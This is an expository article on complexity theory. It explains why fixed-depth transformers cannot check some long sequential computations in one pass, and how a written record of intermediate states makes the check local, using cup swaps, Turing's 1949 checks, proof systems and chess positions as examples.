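# Intermediate State Records as Certificates for Checking Long Computations

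## What a fixed-depth checker can and cannot verify in one pass

A state record is a written list of the intermediate states of a computation. A program or language model that produces an answer (the generator) can write this record alongside the answer, and the system that accepts or rejects the answer (the verifier) can then compare neighbouring entries instead of redoing the work. How much this helps depends on what the verifier could have done without the record. For a neural network that reads a text once, complexity theory gives a fairly precise answer, though it depends on an unproven conjecture.

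### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row in the order ABCDE. Someone swaps pairs of them a thousand times, recording each swap as two positions (1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, and so on), and then claims that the cups are in the order DBEAC. The task is to check whether that claim is true.

The obvious way to find out is to carry out the swaps. The *state* is everything about the past that one needs to apply the next step correctly, which here is just the current order of the cups, one of 120 possibilities. A *transition* is one application of the rule, here a swap that turns one order into the next.

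The claim depends on the sequence of the swaps as well as on which swaps occur. Swap positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3, and ABCDE becomes BCADE. Do the same two swaps the other way round and it becomes CABDE. Nor does the list contain any harmless entries. Change one swap anywhere among the thousand, leave the rest alone, and the final order always comes out different. (If two such lists ended in the same order, undoing the later swaps would show two different swaps turning one order into the same next order, which is impossible.)

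So the test of the final order is a *global check*, because its result depends on the whole input taken in order. A *local check* reads only a small, fixed part of the material. An example would be comparing swap 412 with a written record of the cups' order before and after it. The list of swaps and the final order contain no such pair of orders.

### AC0, TC0 and NC1

Theorists model a checker of limited depth as a circuit, in which input bits pass through logic gates to produce one output bit. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) measure a circuit by its size (the number of gates), its depth (the longest path from an input to the output) and its fan-in (how many wires may enter one gate). A single circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study a family with one circuit for each input length n and ask how size and depth grow with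 n. In all three classes here, size may grow only polynomially. Size roughly measures how much happens in parallel, and depth how many steps must happen in sequence.

AC0 is the weakest of these classes. Its circuits have the same depth for every input length and use AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. An AC0 circuit can answer "Does any swap in the list touch position 5?" by running a small test on every swap at the same time and combining the results with one OR gate.

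TC0 adds the majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. This gate lets a circuit count. For example, a TC0 circuit can decide whether more than half of the swaps touched position 5, while an AC0 circuit provably cannot compute majority. In the cups example, each swap turns an even arrangement into an odd one or the reverse, so the number of swaps determines which 60 of the 120 orders are possible at the end. A TC0 circuit can therefore reject 60 of the 119 wrong answers by counting swaps, but the other 59 pass this test.

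NC1 circuits have gates with two inputs, and their depth may grow with the logarithm of n. The cup problem is in NC1. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) gives the construction for a line-tracing puzzle with the same structure. The circuit combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up a balanced tree. Combining two rearrangements of five items is a lookup in a table of fixed size, so each round adds a constant amount of depth. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, and a list of a million takes twenty.

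Everything in AC0 is in TC0, and everything in TC0 is in NC1, as Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) set out in slides on threshold circuits. The first containment is strict because the majority function is in TC0 but not in AC0, but nobody has proved that the second is strict.

### Why one reading by a transformer is a shallow circuit

The transformer is the network design behind current language models. It turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position first takes a weighted average of information from other positions (attention), and then a small network transforms each position separately. The number of layers is fixed when the model is built, so a longer text does not add any. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a circuit that gets wider with more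 input but not deeper, so information travels at most L steps in one pass through L layers.

The proof that such a pass fits into TC0 replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit that does the same arithmetic, then connects these circuits. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the demanding part is averaging n numbers, which requires threshold gates (gates that count, as majority does). Since the number of layers is constant, the combined circuit also has constant depth. Their survey treats the transformer as a device that reads a string, outputs a probability, and accepts the string if that probability is at least one half, which is what a verifier does.

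The result assumes that the numbers inside the model have about log n bits, roughly enough to write down a position in a text of length n. With only a constant number of bits, the model cannot spread its attention evenly over a long text, and its power drops to AC0. Unlimited precision can make the model much more powerful, but few researchers consider it realistic. The bound is also close to tight at logarithmic precision, because transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the length of their vectors may grow polynomially with the input length.

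Rereading the text does not help a fixed-depth verifier much. He et al. prove that any procedure that runs the model a constant number of times is still a shallow circuit, so the verifier stays within TC0. To go beyond TC0, it must write a chain of tokens whose length grows with the input.

### Barrington's theorem

The cup problem is an instance of a standard problem, the *word problem* of a finite group. A group is a collection of reversible operations, called elements, that one can chain together. In the word problem, the task is to compute the product of a given sequence of elements, or to decide whether that product equals a given element. The 120 rearrangements of five items form the group S5, and the 60 even ones form a smaller group inside it, A5.

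A theorem that David Barrington published in 1986 implies that the word problem of S5 is complete for NC1. The same holds for A5 and for every other fixed group that is not "solvable", a term that the three-cup case below illustrates. Complete means that the problem is in NC1, which the balanced tree shows, and that an AC0 circuit can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. Any yes-or-no question that a circuit of logarithmic depth can answer can therefore be translated easily into a question about where five cups end up. Restricting the moves to swaps does not make the problem easier, because every even rearrangement of five items is a product of exactly four swaps (if fewer are needed, a swap done twice serves as padding). A list of A5 elements thus becomes a list of swaps four times as long.

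Shuffling cups can imitate logic. Suppose x and y are two facts, each either true or false, and a shuffle has four instructions: if x is true, swap the cups in positions 1 and 2; if y is true, swap the cups in positions 2 and 3; then repeat both steps in the same order.

| x | y | Positions swapped | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | none | ABCDE |
| true | false | 1–2, 1–2 | ABCDE |
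| false | true | 2–3, 2–3 | ABCDE |
| true | true | 1–2, 2–3, 1–2, 2–3 | CABDE |

The cups move only if both facts are true, so the final order encodes "x AND y". This works because the two swaps do not commute, meaning their order matters. If the instructions had swapped positions 1 and 2 and positions 4 and 5 instead, the swaps would have cancelled in the last row too.

Gates in a circuit feed other gates, so the output of one AND has to be usable as the input of the next. Barrington achieved this by using cycles through all five positions instead of swaps. Suppose one cycle sends 1→2→3→4→5→1 and another sends 1→3→5→4→2→1. Applying the first, then the second, then the first backwards, then the second backwards sends 1→3→2→5→4→1. This is also a cycle through all five, and a fixed relabelling turns it into whichever five-cycle the next gate needs. For NOT, one appends a fixed rearrangement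 that exchanges the roles of "nothing moved" and "the cycle happened", and OR follows from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of about 4^d moves, which is polynomial in n when d is proportional to log n.

### Three cups have a shortcut

Non-commuting moves alone do not make a problem this hard. A constant-depth circuit can track three cups through a list of swaps of any length, even though those swaps do not all commute.

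With three cups, the AND trick works at the first level of nesting, where its output is a rotation of the cups. Rotations of three cups commute with one another, so everything cancels at the second level. With four cups, the trick works for one more level. A group is called solvable if this nesting always cancels after some fixed number of levels, and five is the smallest number of cups whose rearrangements form a group that is not solvable.

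The shortcut takes two rounds of counting, however long the list is. Every rearrangement of three cups is a rotation, with or without one fixed flip after it, and a flip reverses the effective direction of all later rotations in the list. The circuit first computes whether the number of earlier flips is odd or even, for every place in the list at once. It then adds up the rotations, counting those that follow an odd number of flips as negative, and takes the remainder after division by 3. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) credits the general result, that constant-depth shortcuts exist for solvable groups, to a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues.

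### What follows if TC0 and NC1 differ

Suppose a fixed-depth verifier could correctly judge every claim about five cups, at every length, from only the list of moves and the final order. Running 120 copies in parallel, one for each possible final order, and checking which one accepts would solve the word problem of S5 at constant depth. Every problem in NC1 reduces to this one, so TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. If the two classes differ, no such verifier exists, and every fixed-depth model misjudges at least one claim at infinitely many lengths, because a lookup table could correct the errors at any finite number of lengths.

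*Learning to Read Events*, from November 2026, still calls the separation of TC0 from NC1 the standard conjecture, and a proof does not look close. Chen and colleagues list as a big open problem whether TC0 circuits could solve everything in NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time even to check. Because NEXP contains NC1, a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would settle that question, so theorists have yet to prove even the weaker statement. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

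The bound is also asymptotic, so it does not rule out success at any particular length, and this probably matters more in practice. A balanced tree handles a million swaps in twenty rounds, so a model with several dozen layers might in principle have enough depth for any list it is ever given. *Learning to Read Events* warns that the bound does not establish why a model errs on a finite test. It also notes that trained models pick up shortcuts that work at the lengths they trained on and fail beyond them. He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, on word problems of 8 to 128 elements. Models that had to answer without writing anything first stayed accurate up to some length and then collapsed. Deeper models collapsed at longer lengths, as one would expect if depth is the limiting factor, although a trained model may also fall well short of what its depth allows.

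The unavoidable errors would not be rare on A5. Drawing on a 2013 result by Miles and Viola, He et al. conclude that no shallow circuit can find the product of a long random sequence with essentially better accuracy than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. This too depends on the unproved separation, because a problem that is hard on average is also hard in the worst case. On S5, counting the odd elements raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60.

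### Search and depth

A *certificate* is extra text, supplied with a claim, that lets a weaker checker confirm the claim. The familiar examples come from search problems. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow imagines an employee of Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups of 300. But once somebody names the 300 people, a checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs, and it can look them all up at the same time and feed the results into one big AND. The names are the certificate. They spare the checker the search, and the check that remains is so shallow that an AC0 circuit can do it. (Whether a fast search exists after all is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026.)

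The cup problem requires no search. A short program with five memory cells can read the list once, making each swap in turn, and finish in time proportional to the list's length. A fixed-depth verifier has trouble because the swaps happen one after another and it has only a limited number of layers in which to follow them. Giving it the final order does not help in the way that naming the 300 friends does. A useful certificate has to make up for the verifier's limited depth. The natural candidate is a record of the cups' order after each swap, which replaces one check of the whole sequence with a thousand checks of single swaps.

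## How a written sequence of states makes the check local

Alan Turing proposed checking long computations this way in "Checking a Large Routine", a short talk on how to make sure a computer program is right. He gave it in Cambridge on 24 June 1949, at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer, according to the Turing Archive's catalogue entry (*AMT/B/8*). The printed version contained several transcription errors, which F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones corrected in 1984.

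### Turing's column totals

Turing's first example was an addition, which Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces from the corrected text:

1374 + 5906 + 6719 + 4337 + 7768 = 26104

Someone who has only these numbers must check the sum as a whole, because of the carries. The hundreds digit of the answer depends on the carry from the tens column, which in turn depends on the units column. Now suppose whoever did the sum also wrote down the total of each column.

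| Column | Digits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 1, 5, 6, 4, 7 | 23 |
| Hundreds | 3, 9, 7, 3, 7 | 29 |
| Tens | 7, 0, 1, 3, 6 | 17 |
| Units | 4, 6, 9, 7, 8 | 34 |

Four people could now check one column each without talking to one another. After that, only a smaller addition remains, 3974 + 22130 = 26104. The first number consists of the last digits of the column totals, and the second consists of their tens digits, moved one place to the left.

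The smaller addition still has carries (in its tens column, 7 + 3 makes 10). Writing down the carries instead of the totals gets rid of these too. The units column adds up to 34, so it leaves 4 and carries 3. The tens column adds up to 17, and the 3 carried in makes 20, so it leaves 0 and carries 2. The hundreds column comes to 31 and the thousands column to 26. Once the carries are written down, anyone can check each column without looking at the others. The carry is the state here, because adding the next column requires nothing else from the columns to its right.

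Turing then applied the idea to a program that computes n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) using only addition. The programmer picks points in the program and states what the machine's memory should contain whenever the program reaches each one. Turing's example has seven points, each with its own column in a table. The checker compares the columns for the start and the stop with what the programmer claims for the whole program. For each column, the checker then confirms that the instructions lead from the contents listed there to the contents listed for the next point. Turing noted that the checker can take the columns "in any order and quite independently". Finally, the checker verifies that the program eventually stops, using a number that the programmer says will decrease at every step.

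Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, writes out these statements for Why3, a modern program verifier. The program keeps a value u and two counters, r and s. At the top of the outer loop, u equals r!, and at the top of the inner loop, u equals s × r!. Each pass through the inner loop adds r! to u and 1 to s. Since s × r! + r! = (s + 1) × r!, the second statement stays true after every pass, for every n.

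A state record has a narrower scope, because it covers a single run and contains actual values. For n = 4, the value of u goes through 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 18 and 24, and the checker confirms six additions. This requires no algebra, and no argument that the program will stop, since the record ends with the machine stopped. But a flawless record for n = 4 does not show whether the program works for n = 5.

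### The general construction

Let x1, x2, …, xn be the input items, in order, and let a be the start state. Write F for the update rule, so that F(s, x) is the state that follows state s when the next input item is x. The generator makes a claim about the final state and supplies a record s0, s1, …, sn. The verifier accepts if all of these tests pass:

1. s0 equals a.
2. For every i from 1 to n, si equals F(s(i−1), xi).
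3. sn matches the claim.

That makes n + 2 tests. The claim may specify the complete final state or only a property of it, such as "cup A ends up in first place".

The check should have two properties. *Completeness* means that every true claim has a record that passes, and *soundness* means that no false claim has one. Completeness is easy to achieve because, if the claim is true, the generator can run the computation and write down each state, and this record passes every test.

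To prove soundness, let t0, t1, …, tn be the true states, obtained by starting from a and applying F to each input item in turn. Suppose a record passes every test. Test 1 gives s0 = a = t0. If s(i−1) = t(i−1), then test 2 gives si = F(s(i−1), xi) = F(t(i−1), xi) = ti. By induction, every recorded state is correct, so sn = tn. Test 3 compares sn with the claim, so the claim is true.

A false claim therefore makes at least one test fail, whatever the generator writes. If the start is right, the first comparison that fails marks the first wrong state. The states after it may all be wrong even if every later comparison passes, because later steps can be carried out correctly from a wrong state.

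The proof assumes only that the rule F gives a single result for each state and input item. The moves need not commute or form a solvable group. The final order of five cups is much harder for a shallow circuit to compute than that of three, but with a record, the same kind of check works for both.

### Counting the depth

For the cups, each comparison reads a fixed 18 bits. Seven bits are enough to encode one of the 120 orders and four are enough for one of the ten possible swaps, so an order, a swap and the next order take 7 + 4 + 7 bits. Exactly 1,200 such combinations are valid, so a circuit can use one AND gate to recognise each of them and an OR gate to output 1 if any of them matches. The tests at the start and the end are smaller.

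The circuit runs all these tests at the same time and feeds the results into one AND gate, which has n + 2 inputs for a list of n swaps. From bottom to top, the circuit has a layer of NOT gates, a layer of ANDs, a layer of ORs and the final AND. The number of layers stays the same however long the list is, and the number of gates grows in proportion to n. The check is therefore in AC0 and needs no majority gates, whereas the balanced tree that finds the final order without a record gets deeper as the list grows.

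The same count works for other computations as long as each comparison is shallow. If the states grow with the input, or the update rule involves more than a table lookup, the whole check is one layer deeper than a single comparison.

Since AC0 lies inside TC0, the bound on fixed-depth transformers does not rule out this check. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, prove a similar result for chains of deduction. They represent a deduction problem as a graph whose nodes are intermediate conclusions, with an arrow from one node to another if the second follows from the first. To check a proposed chain, the verifier tests in parallel whether an arrow joins each pair of neighbours, then combines the answers with one AND. They conclude that a constant-depth transformer can do this, given numbers of logarithmic precision and vectors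 whose length may grow polynomially with the input. Finding a chain, by contrast, is complete for NL, a class that contains NC1.

In the cup problem, a node is a step number together with an order of the cups, and exactly one arrow leaves each node until the swaps run out. Feng and colleagues prove that suitable weights for such a verifier exist, but not that a model will learn them in training.

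### A record of four swaps

Start with the cups in the order ABCDE and make four swaps.

| Step | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | ABCDE |
| 1 | 1–2 | BACDE |
| 2 | 2–5 | BECDA |
| 3 | 3–4 | BEDCA |
| 4 | 1–5 | AEDCB |

The verifier runs six tests here: one for the start, one for each of the four swaps, and one that compares AEDCB with the claim. To check step 3, for example, it takes BECDA, exchanges the third and fourth cups, and confirms that the result is BEDCA. This test uses only rows 2 and 3.

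If the order after step 2 changes from BECDA to BCEDA and the rest of the record stays the same, the comparison for step 2 fails, because swapping positions 2 and 5 in BACDE gives BECDA. The comparison for step 3 also fails, because swapping positions 3 and 4 in BCEDA gives BCDEA, while the record has BEDCA. The other four tests pass.

Changing one state in the middle of a cup record always breaks both comparisons that involve it, because a swap never turns two different orders into the same order. Some other computations lose information. For example, an instruction might put the cups back into the order ABCDE, whatever their order was before. If the state just before this instruction is wrong, the comparison between that state and the next one still passes. The comparison between the wrong state and the one before it still fails, and the soundness proof relies on that comparison.

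A dishonest record would change more than one state. Suppose somebody wants to support the false claim that the cups end in the order AECBD. Counting the swaps would not expose this claim, because AECBD also passes the odd-or-even test. If the forger keeps the true record and changes only the last row to AECBD, the comparison for step 4 fails. The forger can fix that by changing the order after step 3 to DECBA, which does lead to AECBD, but then the comparison for step 3 fails. Each further repair moves the failure one step earlier.

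| Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Test that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDE | BACDE | BECDA | BEDCA | AEDCB | final claim |
| ABCDE | BACDE | BECDA | BEDCA | AECBD | step 4 |
| ABCDE | BACDE | BECDA | DECBA | AECBD | step 3 |
| ABCDE | BACDE | DEBCA | DECBA | AECBD | step 2 |
| ABCDE | DABCE | DEBCA | DECBA | AECBD | step 1 |
| ADBCE | DABCE | DEBCA | DECBA | AECBD | start |

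The forger can choose where the break goes but cannot remove it. In each of these records five of the six tests pass, so the verifier has to run all six. With a thousand swaps, a single break could be in any of 1,002 places, and a verifier that ran ten tests at random would find it only about 1% of the time.

### Circuits that output theorems

Complexity theorists have asked how weak a checker can be if it gets help of this kind. *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2011) uses a definition of "proof system" that goes back to Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow. The paper's circuit takes a proof as input and outputs the theorem it proves. For completeness, the circuit must output every true statement of the relevant kind for some proof. For soundness, it must never output a false statement, even if its input is not a valid proof.

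An ordinary verifier, which accepts or rejects, is easy to convert to this form. The new circuit takes a statement and a certificate and runs the check. It outputs the statement if the check passes, and a fixed true statement otherwise.

For the word problem of a finite group, the theorems are the lists of elements h1, h2, …, hn whose product is the identity e, the element that changes nothing. (With cups, these are the lists of shuffles that return every cup to its place.) Beyersdorff and colleagues use the partial products as the proof. The input to the circuit is a list g1, …, g(n−1), and the circuit sets both g0 and gn to e. It then outputs, for every i,

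hi = g(i−1)⁻¹ · gi,

that is, the inverse of one partial product times the next. For n = 3, the product of the outputs is

(e⁻¹ · g1)(g1⁻¹ · g2)(g2⁻¹ · e) = e,

because each g cancels against its own inverse. The same cancellation happens at every length, so the circuit never outputs a false theorem. It can also output every true one. Given a list h1, …, hn whose product is e, the right proof consists of g1 = h1, g2 = h1 · h2, and so on.

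These partial products are the state record of the cup problem, because the product of the first i shuffles describes the order of the cups after i shuffles. Here, though, the circuit recovers the moves from the states instead of testing the states against the moves. For example, it works out from BACDE followed by BECDA that the move swapped positions 2 and 5. To prove theorems about lists that end in another order, one sets gn to that order instead of e.

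Each output element depends on only two neighbouring partial products, so the circuit needs no wide AND gate. It belongs to *NC0*, the class of constant-depth circuits whose gates all have a bounded number of inputs. Each output bit therefore depends on a fixed number of input bits, however long the input is. The word problem of S5 seems to need logarithmic depth without a proof as input, but a circuit from NC0, one of the weakest classes, can process proofs of its theorems.

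### Writing out any computation

The same paper states that every language in NP has an AC0 proof system, a result that was already folklore among complexity theorists. A language here is a set of strings, such as all the true statements of some kind, and it is in NP if a reasonably fast program can confirm that a string belongs to it with the help of a certificate. For the 300 Facebook friends, the names alone were enough. But checking a certificate may also take a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, and then the proof has to contain those steps as well.

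Beyersdorff and colleagues sketch the argument with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. A complete snapshot consists of the symbols on the tape, the position of the reading head and the machine's internal state. The proof is the sequence of snapshots from the start of the computation until the machine accepts.

A snapshot may be very long, so a table of fixed size can't cover every pair of neighbouring snapshots, as it could with the cups. But only about three symbols, those around the head, can change from one snapshot to the next. The circuit can therefore test each small patch of tape separately against the same patch one step earlier. A computation of T steps needs roughly T² of these tests, which is still polynomial if T is, and one AND gate combines their results.

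A machine for an NP problem may have several permitted moves at some points, such as when it guesses a certificate symbol by symbol. The circuit tests that each step is one of these moves. More than one record can pass, and soundness means that any record that passes is an accepting run of the machine.

Krebs, Limaye and colleagues point out in *Small Depth Proof Systems* how much this helps. An AC0 circuit alone cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, but AC0 proof systems capture exactly NP, provided that one simple procedure describes the circuits for all lengths. These systems cannot capture more than NP, because a fast program could guess the proof and evaluate the circuit.

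The record does not have to follow the order of time. In one construction by Krebs and colleagues, the proof lists the value of every gate in a large circuit. The checker tests each gate separately by comparing its listed value with those of its two inputs. The soundness proof is the same induction as before, except that it moves up the circuit gate by gate instead of forward step by step. If any test fails, the proof system outputs a string of zeros, which is always a true statement in this construction.

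### What is lost without the wide AND gate

An NC0 circuit cannot combine the results of a thousand tests, because none of its output bits can depend on all of them. It therefore has to correct any error in the proof locally. The group construction does this automatically, since any two partial products determine some legitimate move. Other constructions in *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* change the theorem instead. In the proof system for adding two binary numbers, the proof contains the two numbers and the carries. Wherever a carry does not fit the digits, the circuit changes the digits to match, so the sum it outputs is always correct.

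This technique works for some hard problems but fails for some very easy ones. Certain NP-complete languages have NC0 proof systems, but 0\*1\*, the set of strings of zero or more 0s followed by zero or more 1s, does not. An AC0 circuit can recognise these strings without any proof by checking that no 1 comes directly before a 0.

The reason is easiest to see for a closely related set, the strings that contain exactly one 1. Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues (2012) give a counting proof in *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth*, the full version of the 2011 paper. Suppose that each output bit depends on at most c bits of the proof. For every position i, some setting of at most c proof bits puts a 1 there. The rest of the output must then be 0, whatever the remaining proof bits are. So at least a fraction 1/2^c of all proofs produce the string with its 1 in position i. There are n such strings,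 and no proof produces two of them, so n can be at most 2^c. With c = 10, the system fails for strings longer than 1,024 bits.

This result also holds for 0\*1\*, because a circuit can compare neighbouring bits to mark where the zeros end and the ones begin. An NC0 proof system for 0\*1\* would therefore give one for strings with exactly one 1.

Krebs and colleagues show that every regular language (a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one reading) has a proof system whose circuit depth grows only like log log n, even when each gate has a bounded number of inputs. The proofs include the machine's states at both ends of longer and longer stretches of the input, arranged as a binary tree. Each output symbol depends only on the tests along its path to the top of the tree, which is about twenty tests for an input of a million symbols.

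That is too little for NP in general. Krebs and colleagues report a result by Srikanth Srinivasan about error-correcting codes, in which any two valid strings differ in a fixed fraction of their positions. In a circuit of small depth with two-input gates, some proof bit can affect only a few output bits. But if flipping that bit changes the output, it must turn one valid string into another and so change many bits. The depth must therefore grow at least as fast as log n, which is also the depth needed to build a wide AND from two-input gates.

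Checking one particular computation requires the wide AND for a simpler reason. An NC0 proof system may output a theorem about a different list of swaps from the one in question, so the verifier has to check that all n swaps match the originals, which takes an AND over n results. AC0 is therefore the more relevant class for checking a given claim.

Beyersdorff and colleagues also describe proofs that give the state only every k steps, which shortens the record but requires a larger test for each block of k steps.

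### What the verifier must hold independently

Besides the record and the claim, the soundness proof uses the true input, the start state and the update rule. The verifier must get all three from a source that the generator does not control.

Suppose the generator copies the list of swaps into its record, and the verifier reads this copy instead of the original. The copy lists the swaps 1–2, 1–2, 2–5, 4–5, which take the cups from ABCDE through BACDE, ABCDE and AECDB to AECBD. Every test passes, so the verifier accepts the false claim from the forgery above. The record is correct for the copied swaps, but they differ from the original ones. The group construction shows that any sequence of orders is a correct record of some list of shuffles, so a record without the true list proves nothing about the computation in question.

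A verifier without the true start state would accept the last forgery in the table, which starts from ADBCE and applies all four real swaps correctly.

The update rule is easier to overlook. "Swap 1–2, then swap 2–3" could refer to positions in the row, as it does here, or to the cups that started in those positions. Starting from ABCDE, the first reading leads to BCADE and the second to CABDE. Each reading produces a record in which every step follows from the previous one, so a verifier can tell which record is right only if it already knows the rule.

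Feng and colleagues consider two ways a language model could hold the rule. The graph of valid steps may be in the text the model reads, or the model may have memorised it during training. Their theorem covers both cases, but for the second it assumes that the memorised graph is correct. If that graph contains an invalid step, the model can approve a record containing the same step, even if it makes every comparison correctly.

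## What must be written for boards, variable tables and running totals

For the five cups, the record needs only their order after each swap. What to record is less obvious for chess positions, computer programs and sums. If a record leaves out something that a later step depends on, a verifier can make every comparison correctly and still accept a false answer. Without a record, some of these tasks are as hard to check as the cup problem, while a fixed-depth verifier could in principle check others.

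### Four kinds of variable update

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into four levels by how they change their variables. A variable can be anything that holds a value, and the benchmark presents the same updates as program code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes and people moving between rooms.

| Update | Example | How to find the final value of x | Difficulty |
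|---|---|---|---|
| Written once | `let x = 4` | Find the line that sets x | AC0 |
| Overwritten by value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Find the last line that sets x | AC0 |
| Updated from its own value | `x = x + 5` | Find the last line that set x to a constant, then add up the later increases | TC0 |
| Assigned from another variable | `x = y` | Follow the copies in order | NC1-complete |

These classes apply when the number of variables is fixed and each variable has a fixed number of possible values. At the third level, for example, the values wrap around at some limit, like the hours on a clock.

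At the first two levels, what happened to x before its last write doesn't matter. A circuit can find that write by testing all the lines that set x in parallel, checking for each whether a later line also sets x. At the third level the circuit has to count, which AC0 circuits can't do. Even when x has only two possible values and every line adds 1, the answer depends on whether the number of lines is odd or even.

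At the fourth level, the value x receives depends on what y holds at the time, and y may have received its value from z. Three copies make a swap (`tmp = x`, `x = y`, `y = tmp`), so a program with five variables and a spare can simulate any sequence of cup swaps. The fourth level is therefore NC1-hard, and it is the only one of the four levels that covers all tasks with a finite number of states.

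The names of the levels are only a rough guide. The formal definition uses a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965, which breaks any finite system of updates down into basic components. Some components overwrite a value, and others count up to a prime number and start again. The rest are non-commutative groups, such as A5, that cannot be broken down further. A task needs the fourth level only if it contains one of these groups. Swaps among two, three or four variables contain no such group, so the shortcuts for solvable groups still work for them. The third level covers adding a constant to a variable, but not every update of a variable from its own value. For example, `x = f[x]`, where f is a table that rearranges five values, can be as hard as the cups if the program uses several such tables.

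The paper also proves which problems an idealised transformer can solve when each position divides its attention equally among the positions that match best. With numbers of logarithmic precision, this transformer can solve every problem on the first three levels, using one layer for each overwriting component and eight for each counting component. If TC0 and NC1 differ, it cannot solve any problem that needs the fourth level. A state record is therefore not strictly necessary for tasks on the first three levels, although we can infer little from this about what a trained model will manage.

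An error in a variable disappears if the program overwrites the variable before using it. For the benchmark's sequences, the paper measures the share of steps at which a change to a variable could affect the final result. The median share is 8% on the first two levels, 76% on the third and 75% on the fourth.

Giving every result a new name does not make a task easier. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) study puzzles of the form a = −1, b = +a, c = −b in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. Each puzzle sets every variable only once but computes most of them from another variable. Solving this version only requires counting the minus signs, but the problem becomes NC1-complete when rearrangements of five items replace the signs. In this example, the state record is the list of solved values, b = −1 and c = +1. To check c = +1, a verifier needs only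 the clause c = −b and the recorded value of b.

### Cup swaps as chess moves

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that tracking the pieces on a chessboard can be as hard as tracking the cups. In their version of the task, the input is a starting position and a list of moves, and the output is the final position. Each move is written as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. The rules on draws do not apply.

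The proof places a black rook on a8 and four black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. These five pieces play the part of the cups. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black makes six moves:

a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8, a6–a8

The two pieces come down to different rows, pass each other and go back up. Each move is along a row or column, so a rook and a queen can both make it. Between these moves, White moves one piece back and forth between a1 and b1, and after six moves that piece is back where it started. Similar sequences swap the other pairs.

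Each cup swap becomes a fixed block of twelve moves, six for each side. A circuit can translate all the swaps at once, because each block depends only on its own swap. After a thousand swaps, or 12,000 moves, the rook stands on a8 exactly when the cup that started in first place is back in first place. Deciding whether the rook is on a8 is therefore NC1-hard, and so is finding the whole position.

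The proof relies on a notation that gives only the squares, so the move a8–a7 does not show whether the rook or a queen is moving. Standard chess notation gives the piece and the square where it arrives, so the same move would be Ra7 for the rook and Qa7 for a queen. A verifier could then find the rook by looking for Black's last move that begins with R. In this notation, the rook's location is a variable that each rook move overwrites with an explicit value.

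Stories also vary in how much of the new state each sentence gives. "The book goes into box 3" gives both the object and its new place, but "Alice and Carl trade coins" leaves out which coins they are holding. Merrill and colleagues point out that their version with traded coins is NC1-complete, while a format that Kim and Schuster used in 2023 to test models on stories is not.

These long sequences could not occur in an ordinary game, because they involve no captures or pawn moves. The international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022) end a game in a draw once each player has made 75 consecutive moves without a capture or pawn move. Here that would happen during the thirteenth swap. The rule also limits the length of any game, since players eventually run out of captures and pawn moves. The hardness result therefore concerns how the pieces move when the rules on draws are ignored.

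### Piece positions are not enough

A list of positions makes the check local. Chess programs usually write a position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which has six fields. The *PGN Reference*, a standard for storing chess games as text, gives the entries for the start of a game and the first three moves:

| Move | Pieces | To move | Castling | En passant | Clock | Move number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
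| start | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR` | w | KQkq | – | 0 | 1 |
| e2–e4 | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR` | b | KQkq | e3 | 0 | 1 |
| c7–c5 | `rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR` | w | KQkq | c6 | 0 | 2 |
| g1–f3 | `rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R` | b | KQkq | – | 1 | 2 |

Capital letters stand for white pieces, small letters for black ones (n is a knight), and digits for runs of empty squares. To check the last move, the verifier confirms that a white knight went from g1 to f3, that knights can move this way, and that the other 62 squares are unchanged. In the remaining fields, it checks that Black is next to move, that the en passant field is empty again, and that the clock, which counts the moves since the last capture or pawn move, has gone from 0 to 1. For some moves the verifier must also check the squares in between,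 and for every move it must check that the player's own king is not left under attack. The board has 64 squares however long the game lasts, so the depth of this comparison is constant.

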